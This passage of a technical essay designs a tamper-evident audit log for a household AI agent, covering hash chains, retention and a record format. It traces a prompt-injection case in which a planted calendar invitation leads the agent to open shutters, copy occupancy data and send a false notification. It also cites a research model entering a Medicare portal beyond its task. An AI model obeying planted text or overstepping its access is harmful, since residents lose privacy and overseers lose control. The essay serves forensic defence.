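For a household, the best arrangement is probably to run a gateway on a small separate computer, close the agent's other routes to the shutters and notifications, and compare the gateway's log with the devices' own records. If the shutters' record shows them opening at 11:00:04 and the gateway has no matching call, something bypassed the gateway. The gateway can record the text of a command run on the host, but not everything the command then does. An operating-system recorder would fill that gap if it sent its entries to the separate computer immediately.

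### Before the action and after it

The recorder should write one entry before each action and another after it. The earlier entry records the intention, meaning the exact call that the software is about to carry out. If the recorder wrote only afterwards, a command that crashed the computer or switched off the recorder would leave no trace. If it wrote only beforehand, the log would list failed actions as though they had succeeded. Here is how Thursday's log might have ended if the power had failed during the run:

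```
Thu 11:00:08  call 2  intention  copy occupancy history to shared folder
Thu 11:00:09  call 2  outcome    OK
Thu 11:00:11  call 3  intention  notify "routine airing complete"
```

Call 3 has no recorded outcome. The notification may have gone out before the power failed, so an investigator should treat the result as unknown and check the phone.

The software also needs a rule for when the recorder can't write down the agent's intention, perhaps because the disk is full. It would be sensible for the software to refuse to open doors or copy files then, since an attacker could otherwise fill the disk and act unrecorded, but it should still send a smoke warning.

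### Chaining the entries together

Hash chaining makes later changes to a log easier to detect by tying each entry to all those before it. If r_i is entry number i, its link in the chain is

```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two vertical bars mean that the software joins the previous link and the new entry end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it needs a fixed starting value. The worked design in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS". With invented and much shortened hashes, Thursday's three actions would give:

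```
h1 = H(GENESIS || "shutters: open, all rooms")          = 7a1f
h2 = H(7a1f || "command: copy occupancy history")       = c93e
h3 = H(c93e || "notify: routine airing complete")       = 05bd
```

An intruder who wants to hide the theft changes the second entry to "copy weather data". A checking program recomputes the second link, gets 61d8 instead of c93e, and reports the mismatch. If the intruder also replaces c93e with 61d8, the check fails at the third link, 05bd, because the recorder computed it from c93e. The intruder therefore has to recompute every later link, which anyone who can write to the log can do, since the hash function is public. The rewritten log, which might end in e240, would pass every internal check. Only someone who had kept a copy of 05bd elsewhere could show that the log was false.

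Cutting off the end of the log takes even less work. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, notes that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the intruder deletes the third entry, the first two still pass the check. To detect the deletion, the checker needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

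| Change to the log | Chain alone | Chain and a copy of the latest hash elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry but not the later links | Detected | Detected |
| Someone removes the last entries | Missed | Detected |
| Someone rewrites the log and recomputes the links | Missed | Detected |
| The recorder accepts a false entry | Missed | Missed |
| An action never reaches the recorder | Missed | Missed |

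In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* described a method that takes little computation and protects entries written before an attacker captures the machine. According to *VCT* (2026), the scheme combines a hash chain with changing keys. The machine uses a secret key to compute a code for each entry, then derives the next key with a one-way function and discards the old one. An intruder who captures the machine on Thursday finds Thursday's key but can't use it to recover Monday's key and forge Monday's codes. A trusted person or machine keeps the starting key to check the entries.

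Kelsey himself warned, in an email that Travis H. (2006) quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs work only if the machine writes truthful entries. If the model falsely gives "nightly backup" as its reason for copying the occupancy history, and the recorder stores that reason as a fact, the chain will preserve the false reason unchanged.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that the logger itself might be dishonest. In their scheme, auditors repeatedly challenge the logger to prove that particular entries are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the one it showed them before. They arranged the hashes in a tree, so the work of each proof grows with the logarithm of the log's length. A tree of a million entries has about 20 levels, whereas a proof from a simple chain may require recomputing hundreds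 of thousands of links. Crosby and Wallach reported speeds of more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second. A household with a few hundred entries a day can use the simple chain, but it still needs an auditor.

### Where to keep the latest hash

The auditor can be the owner's phone or a relative's computer, as long as the agent can't overwrite what is stored there. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain, which makes sense for parties who don't trust one another but seems excessive for a family. The recorder should send the hash directly to the auditor, because the agent could substitute a false one if the hash went through its notification tool.

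*AuthGuard-R* notes that the interval between copies determines how much recent history an attacker could destroy without immediate detection. If a copy is made each midnight, an intruder at 11:05 on Thursday could rewrite everything since Wednesday night, including all three actions. For high-risk uses, *AuthGuard-R* suggests making a copy after every privileged action. In the household, privileged actions could include operating any door or shutter, copying a file, and changing the standing orders.

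A hash can't restore the original entries, so the recorder should send the entries to the second machine too, encrypted if other people can use that machine.

### When the evidence contains instructions

The log has to preserve Monday's invitation word for word, because the investigator may need to match its phrases or replay the run. Many investigators will give those records to a language model, as AgentTracer and AgentSight do, and that model reads the invitation in the same context as its own instructions. An attacker could add a sentence aimed at this model, such as a claim that the owner had reviewed the entry and found it harmless. The observer model in Zheng and colleagues' test recognised the attack correctly, but the planted text targeted the coding agent, so the test provides little evidence about attacks on the observer itself.

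The most natural way for an owner to investigate is to ask the household agent why the shutters opened. This is also the riskiest way, because the agent then loads the invitation again while it has access to the shutters, the command tool and the orders file.

A separate model with no tools and no lasting memory is safer, since hostile text can then corrupt only its answer. Ordinary code should follow the references between entries and pass the results to the model. The model should cite an entry number for each claim so that code can look up the entry. The investigator can also run the analysis twice, once with the outside text and once with neutral labels in its place, and personally read the originals if the conclusions differ. None of this guarantees a correct answer. METR's analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, even though nobody had planted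 text to influence them.

### What a household log reveals

A reader of the log could learn a great deal about the people in a house from 200 actions a day. The last light turned off at night and the first shutter opened in the morning show when they sleep. Door locks and motion sensors show when the house is empty, and extra activity on a Saturday night suggests visitors. The saved contexts add the contents of calendars and emails. If the agent has ever read the occupancy history, a log of full contexts contains a second copy of the data the attacker wanted.

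Residents may also misuse the log against one another. Whoever installed the agent probably controls the administrator's account, and could check when a partner came home or what a teenager asked the agent at midnight. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the administrator has the key. The recorder could note each time someone reads the log and show that note to every adult in the house. This would discourage casual spying, but it would also alert a controlling partner that someone had looked for evidence of their behavior. The dilemma doesn't arise for data the household has deleted, which is a reason to keep less.

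### Deleting text while the chain still verifies

Deletion seems to conflict with a hash chain, because removing an entry breaks the links after it. The solution is to keep the sensitive text, or payload, outside the chain and put only a hash of it inside:

```
c_i = H(salt_i || payload_i)
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || m_i || c_i)
```

Here m_i is the part of the entry that stays, such as its number, the run and the type of action. The salt is a long random value that the recorder generates for each payload and stores beside it. While the payload exists, anyone with access can recompute c_i and confirm that the text is genuine. When the household deletes the payload and the salt, c_i stays in place and the chain still verifies.

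Without a salt, someone could recover a deleted payload from its hash by guessing. A payload that contains only the minute when someone went to bed has 1,440 possible values, and a computer could hash them all in an instant to find the match. A random salt makes such guessing impractical, as long as the household deletes the salt along with the payload.

Kodathala gets the same result by encrypting the payloads and clearing them on request without removing their rows. Copies on other machines need to be encrypted and cleared too. Exact times and tool names in the permanent part of each entry would still show when the family gets up, so the recorder can put the exact time in the payload and leave only the date in the chain.

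An intruder would also want to use the delete function, so the agent should have no access to it. The log should record who requested each deletion and which payloads it removed. Waiting a week before deleting the text would give the other residents time to object.

### The space a year of records takes

The table estimates the size of a year of records for a hypothetical household whose agent takes 200 actions a day across 40 runs. The estimate assumes two 500-byte entries per action, six model calls per run, and about 80 kilobytes of context per call.

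| Records | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Action entries | 0.2 MB | 73 MB |
| Full context of every model call | 19.2 MB | 7 GB |
| Contexts with repeated items stored once (20 KB of new text per run) | 0.8 MB | 292 MB |
| 50 camera images of 500 KB each | 25 MB | 9.1 GB |

Even the full version would fit on a cheap memory stick. A broad operating-system log would need more space, 438 gigabytes a year at the 1.2 gigabytes a day that BackTracker produced on a busy machine, though AgentSight's filter discards events unrelated to the agent. Cost is a poor reason to delete text early, so the household can decide how long to keep it based on privacy and how long an attack is likely to go undiscovered.

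### Twelve weeks before anyone was told

A breach in Australia in 2026 shows how long that delay can be. An experimental OpenAI model working on a research task about spending on medicines gained access to non-public parts of the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The breach was not a prompt injection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, whose timeline is based on documents tabled in parliament, uses eastern Australian time, in which it was already the early morning of 19 June.

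| Australian date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
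| 18 September | Its staff are still checking logs against OpenAI's account | 91 |

An organisation that kept its logs for 30 or 60 days would have deleted the relevant entries before the email arrived. With a 90-day limit, it would have deleted them on 17 September, while staff were still checking. The check was worth making because OpenAI's account changed. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the later statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) included credentials among the things the model retrieved.

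Keeping the logs would not have been enough to uncover an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. OpenAI found the activity by reviewing its own records after the Hugging Face attack. That review now covers tests since November 2025 and about 50 petabytes of data, and costs more than US$500,000 a day.

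A household may also learn of an attack from outside, perhaps when a software company announces that invitations sent months ago could carry hidden instructions. One case can't establish the right period for a home, but it is a good reason to distrust a default of 30 days. The household might use this schedule, in which six months is about twice the 91 days in the table:

| Material | How long to keep it |
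|---|---|
| Camera images | One week, unless the agent acted on them |
| Contexts and tool results from ordinary runs | Six months |
| The context of a run that changed a standing order, schedule or pattern | While the change is in use, and six months after |
| Action entries without payloads | Two years |

The third row matters most for planted orders. An order written in January may do nothing until December, and a flat six-month limit would have erased the invitation by then. If anyone suspects an attack, the recorder should suspend all scheduled deletion until the investigation ends.

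### Legal duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the article doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit decisions and safety functions in certain regulated products. An agent that manages shutters and a calendar would probably not count as high-risk, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of users.

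These duties have not yet taken effect. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so a resident generally can't use it to make another resident delete a log kept at home. This exemption doesn't cover a company that stores or processes the log for the family. In 2014, under an earlier directive with the same exemption, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that using a home security camera that also filmed the public street was not a purely household activity. A family whose agent saves pictures of passers-by may therefore have legal duties towards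 them.

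## A combined record, followed through one incident

The format below for entries in a household's log combines what the four views require in one action record. The shutter incident serves as a test case.

### The fields of an action record

| Field | Type | Contents | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `id`, `time` | Identifier, timestamp | The entry's own label and when the recorder wrote it | Code |
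| `action`, `target` | Tool name, exact settings | The call as the software is about to carry it out | Code, copying the model's call |
| `run` | Identifier | The run to which the action belongs | Code |
| `trigger`, `parent` | Event type, reference | What kind of event started the run, and which entry recorded it | Code |
| `cause_kind` | One of five values | Request, deliberation, standing order, pattern or "none of these" | Code, after looking up the cause |
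| `cause_id`, `cause_version` | Reference, version and lines | The item on which the agent acted | Model names the item, code adds the version |
| `authority` | Reference and result of the check | The permission that covers the action, or "none found" | Code |
| `inputs_present` | List of references | Everything in the context at the time of the call | Code |
| `inputs_named` | List of references | The sources that the model gives for the call and its settings | Model |
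| `reason` | Short text | The model's stated reason | Model |
| `model`, `context_hash` | Name and version, hash | Which model made the call, and a hash that identifies the saved context | Code |
| `outcome` | OK, failed, refused or unknown | The result, in a second entry after the action | Code |
| `prev_hash` | Hash | The link to the previous entry in the chain | Code |

The model may therefore fill in only the cause, the named inputs and the reason. Wang and colleagues would call these values "declared", because the agent reports them about itself. They call a link "instrumented" if the running software recorded it, and "inferred" if a person or model worked it out afterwards. In the records below, a tilde (~) marks each declared value.

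Code sets `cause_kind` from the item it finds, whatever the model calls that item. If the model gives "the owner's request" as the cause but refers to entry 7 in the calendar, the code finds a calendar entry and records the kind as "none of these". If the model refers only to its own reasoning, the code records the kind as "deliberation", and the identifier points to the saved passage.

### When the cause is missing

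Sometimes the model names no cause, or code can't match the one it names.

| Situation | What the recorder writes |
|---|---|
| The model names no cause | "None given" |
| The model names an item that doesn't exist | The name as the model gave it, marked "unresolved" |
| The item exists, but the software hadn't loaded it in this run | The reference, marked "not in context" |
| The file changed after the software loaded it | The version that the software loaded, with a note of the newer one |
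| The model names several items | All of them |
| The software can't tell what started the run | Trigger "unknown" |

The recorder always writes the entry and never fills a gap with a guess, such as the owner's most recent message. Whether the action goes ahead depends on the authority check and on how sensitive the action is, not on whether a cause was recorded.

If an investigator finds the cause weeks later, the recorder adds a new entry, because editing the old one would break the hash chain. The new entry refers to the old one, marks the causal link as inferred, and names the method used to infer it, such as a replay.

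### What published formats offer

A household would do better to use an existing format if one had these fields. Three candidates come close in different ways.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common way for programs to report what they are doing. A program reports each operation as a span, which has a start, an end and usually a parent span, and the project's conventions set standard names for the details recorded in it. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the names for generative AI. They cover the tool, its settings and its result, the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the documents retrieved, and model settings such as temperature and seed. An investigator could use much of this for a replay, but the list has no name for the cause of an action or the authority behind it. The parent span shows which operation an action was part of, which is closer to the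 `run` field than to a cause.

The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists their status as "Development" and makes recording the messages sent to the model optional, so an owner who keeps the default settings may have no context to replay. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* states that the conventions are now in a separate repository and that the old copy is no longer maintained. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the software vendor TrueFoundry's blog, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. He advises developers to treat the names they use as a versioned interface and to add their own fields beside the standard ones. The household's software could record the cause and authority in such fields.

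*PROV-AGENT* (2025), from a team that includes researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extends the W3C's standard PROV vocabulary to AI agents in scientific computing. It links prompts, responses and decisions to the rest of a workflow and its results, partly through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. The extension is a research model with open-source software for capturing the data, not a W3C standard.

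PROV can already hold some of the household's fields. Its relation for the start of an activity can name a trigger, and a record can name the plan that a PROV agent was following. That plan could be a version of a standing order. Both are links between items, though, and no single field gives the kind of cause. The additions that *PROV-AGENT* lists in its abstract don't include the authority for an action. Wang and colleagues found nothing in the published description about protecting the records from tampering.

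*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes the format that looks most like the household's. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not itself a standard, although its title includes the words "A Standard Logging Format". Anyone can submit an individual draft, and submission doesn't mean that the IETF has endorsed or adopted it. The IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual draft with no intended status as a published IETF document. The August revision expires on 19 February 2027 unless a newer version replaces it, and under its own terms it can be cited only as "work in progress".

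Each record in the draft has 12 mandatory fields. One of them, `parent_record_id`, must contain the identifier of the previous record in the same session, whether or not one action caused the other. In the draft's example, a payment agent checks a sanctions list, receives the result, approves a £500 transfer and makes it, so the order of the records happens to match the logic of the task. In Thursday's run, the notification's parent would be the copy command and the copy command's parent would be the shutters, although neither parent caused the action after it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues leave order in time out of their list of provenance links and record it with timestamps.

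Other fields in the draft come closer to recording why the agent acted. The record that opens a session can include a `trigger`, such as "scheduled", but this field is optional and doesn't have to identify the job. A decision record also has an optional field for the policy that governed the decision. Nothing in the format would connect Thursday's session to the one on Monday that changed the orders file.

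Sharif's draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records. This protects privacy, but the log would contain only a hash of "open, all rooms", so the text has to be kept in a separate store, linked by the record's identifier. The draft doesn't require a salt, so someone could still guess the shutter setting from its hash.

The draft still has features worth copying. Every record must show whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action, and must name the recorder if it isn't the agent. Programs that process the records should keep any unfamiliar fields, so the household could add its own without breaking the format.

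| Format | Status | Field for the cause of an action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions | In development, with no official release by 21 August 2026 | None in the list that OpenTelemetry published before the move |
| PROV-AGENT | Research model with open-source software | No single field; PROV has links for a trigger and a plan |
| Agent Audit Trail | Individual draft, not a standard | None for actions in general; optional trigger for a session and policy for a decision |

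### Monday and Thursday in the log

For the shutter incident, we assume that the household's software records the result of each authority check but doesn't yet block anything. In Monday's run, after changing the household orders, the agent also saved a note in its memory to keep the weekly airing there. The earlier logs left this out.

The records below use short identifiers and combine the entries from before and after each action. They leave out the model's name and most of the hashes. `v` stands for version.

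```
m1  Mon 08:00:00  timer: job "morning briefing" v3
    run r204      parent none

m2  Mon 08:00:02  calendar: read today's events                     OK
    run r204      parent m1
    cause         standing order: ~job "morning briefing" v3
    authority     job "morning briefing" v3, approved by owner
    loaded        12 events, including i7 (invitation, outside sender)

m3  Mon 08:00:21  write: household orders v8, lines 21-23           OK
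    run r204      parent m1
    cause         none of these: ~i7
    authority     none found
    inputs        present: 14 items        named: ~i7
    reason        ~"adding the weekly airing from the calendar"
    hashes        context 8e21             previous 51d0

m4  Mon 08:00:24  write: memory note n52                            OK
    run r204      parent m1
    cause         none of these: ~i7
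    authority     none found
    text          "keep the weekly airing in the household orders"
```

Thursday's three actions relied on one planted line each:

```
t1  Thu 11:00:00  timer: job "household orders" v2
    run r329      parent none

t2  Thu 11:00:04  shutters: open, all rooms                         OK
    run r329      parent t1
    cause         standing order: ~household orders v8, line 21
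    authority     none found (owner last approved v7)
    inputs        present: 5 items         named: ~household orders v8
    reason        ~"scheduled airing, per household orders"
    hashes        context b660             previous 07fa

t3  Thu 11:00:09  command: copy occupancy history to shared folder  OK
    cause         standing order: ~household orders v8, line 22
    other fields  as t2, apart from the hashes

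t4  Thu 11:00:12  notify: "routine airing complete"                 OK
    cause         standing order: ~household orders v8, line 23
    other fields  as t2, apart from the hashes
```

### From the shutters back to the invitation

The investigator starts with the time at which the shutter controller reports that the shutters opened, and follows the references from there.

| Query | Field | Answer |
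|---|---|---|
| 1. Which call opened the shutters? | `time`, `action` | t2 |
| 2. What started that run? | `parent` | t1, the timer for a job that the owner created |
| 3. On what did the agent act? | `cause_id`, `cause_version` | Household orders v8, line 21 |
| 4. Had the owner permitted it? | `authority` | No permission found; the owner last approved v7, which has no such line |
| 5. Who wrote line 21? | Version history of the file | The agent, in m3, during Monday's briefing |
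| 6. What was in the context then? | `inputs_present` | 14 items |
| 7. Which of them led to the line? | `inputs_named` | i7, according to the model |
| 8. How did i7 get into the context? | `loaded` | The calendar tool returned it in m2 |

The calendar read in m2 is the injection point, three days and three hours before the shutters opened.

Two of these answers depend partly on the model. In query 3, the model named line 21 as the cause. Code confirmed that version 8 was in the context and contained the line, and none of the other four items mentioned shutters. The answer is therefore very likely correct, and a replay of Thursday's run without the three lines could test it.

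Query 7 needs more support, because planted text could have made the model name the wrong source. Suppose the phrase "weekly airing" appears in the invitation and in none of the other 13 items as they were before the change. Suppose the agent also writes the order in 12 of 20 unedited replays of m3 and in none of 20 replays with the invitation removed. If the invitation made no difference, all 12 would fall among the unedited replays by chance about once in 44,000 times.

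### Everything that has to be undone

The investigator now searches forwards from the invitation, first through everything that Monday's run wrote after loading it, and finds m3, the memory note in m4 and the ordinary morning briefing. No later run has loaded the note yet. If the owner had deleted only the three lines, the agent might later have read the note and put them back.

The owner next searches for runs that could have acted on the new lines. The software inserts the orders file into every run, so all 125 runs from r205 to r329 had version 8 in their context. At five actions a run, that is 625 actions. Only t2, t3 and t4 have the planted lines recorded as their cause, so the owner should deal with those immediately. But the model could have left the lines out of another record, so the sensitive actions among the 625 are worth checking by hand. If the agent takes ten sensitive actions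 a day, there are about 30 to check.

The last search follows `parent` forwards, using Home Assistant's context identifiers, to find any automation triggered by the shutters opening. There was none in this incident.

Before repairing anything, the owner should pause the household-orders job, stop sharing the folder and save a copy of the evidence.

| What the searches found | Repair | What the repair can't undo |
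|---|---|---|
| Lines 21-23 of the household orders | Delete them and approve the result as v9 | Nothing further |
| Memory note n52 | Delete it | Nothing further |
| Invitation i7 | Delete it from the calendar | Nothing further |
| Open shutters | Close them | Anyone outside could see in until then |
| Copy of the occupancy history | Delete it and check who has opened the folder | Someone may already have downloaded it |
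| The notification | Send a correction to everyone who received it | The delay it caused |

The job itself is genuine, and its message hasn't changed. The owner can restart it once version 9 is in place.

### Why did the shutters open?

A resident who asks this shouldn't have to read the log. A model with no tools can write an answer like this one:

> The shutters opened at 11:00 on Thursday because the household's agent followed an instruction in its orders file. The log contains no record of anyone in the house approving that instruction. The agent wrote the instruction into the file on Monday morning, almost certainly because of text in a calendar invitation from outside the household. Following the same instruction, the agent copied the record of when people are at home to a shared folder and sent the message that called the airing routine. The log doesn't show who wrote the invitation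 or whether anyone has opened the copy.

The claims in the answer are not equally certain:

| Claim | Certainty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the shutters in a run that a timer started | As certain as the log itself | The shutter controller's history agrees with t2 |
| The agent was following line 21 | Very likely | The model named the line, and nothing else in the context mentioned shutters |
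| The agent added line 21, with no approval on record | As certain as the log itself | The file's version history and the authority check |
| The invitation led it to add the line | Almost certain | The named source, the matching phrase and the replays |
| Who wrote the invitation, and who has read the copy | Unknown | Neither event took place where the recorder could observe it |

The answer states its certainty in words because nobody has measured how often this kind of trace is right, so a percentage would look more exact than it is. It also leaves out the invitation's title and the sender's address. The calendar's owner can see those, but another resident doesn't need them to understand what happened.

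### Taking one field away at a time

Removing a field shows which questions depend on it.

| Field removed | Question without an answer | What the investigator can still find |
|---|---|---|
| `parent` | What started Thursday's run? | The whole path to the invitation, because it goes through the orders file |
| `cause_version` | What did the order contain when the agent followed it, and which run wrote that line? | That the agent acted on the household orders |
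| `inputs_present` and `inputs_named` | Which item led the agent to write the order? | That the agent wrote it during Monday's briefing |
| `reason` | How did the agent account for the action at the time? | The whole path to the invitation |
| `prev_hash` | Has anyone changed the log since? | The same path, if nobody has |

Without the version, the trace would stop at one of the owner's own files. The investigator could still open the current file, but wouldn't know whether line 21 was there on Thursday or who had added it. The attack would look like an order the owner had forgotten giving.

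Each list of inputs partly makes up for the loss of the other. If only the model's list is missing, the investigator still has 14 items to test by search and replay. If only the code's list is missing, the model's answer has no independent check. If both are missing, somebody could still match the words of the invitation in the saved context to the calendar by hand, unless the household has deleted that context.

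Removing the stated reason would harm the trace least, because no query in the backward trace uses it. Monday's reason would still help a developer choose a repair, since it shows that the agent treated the airing as something from the calendar and not as a message from the owner.

Unlike the other fields, the previous hash could be removed without changing the answer to any query. But an intruder could then have edited m3 to name the owner as the author of lines 21 to 23, and the investigator would have no way to tell.

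### What the full record can't settle

Suppose Monday's calendar had also contained an entry from the owner's sister, "air the house every Thursday". With both the invitation and her entry in the context, either could have led the agent to add the airing. The replays might produce the order 12 times out of 20 with both items present, 11 times without the invitation, 12 times without the sister's entry, and never with both removed. The investigator could conclude that the agent needed at least one of them, but not which one it had followed on Monday. The model might name one if asked, but that would be only its own account. The copy of the occupancy history would be easier to explain, because only the invitation mentioned that history.

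Inaction is also hard to explain. If planted text causes the agent not to pass on a smoke sensor's warning, the log will show that the warning entered the context and that the run ended without a notification. A replay without the planted text might show that the agent would normally have sent the warning, but somebody first has to notice that the notification is missing.

An outsider can also trick a person into giving the order. If a caller who claims to be from the shutter company persuades the owner to type it, every field in the record will be correct. The recorded cause will be a request, the authority check will pass, and the trace will end at the owner's message because the phone call took place outside the system.

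Finally, the record can't show what the sender intended. The invitation came from an address outside the household, but an attacker may have taken over the sender's account, or the sender may be a neighbour whose own agent wrote the invitation after reading planted text. To check the second possibility, the investigator would also need that agent's log.
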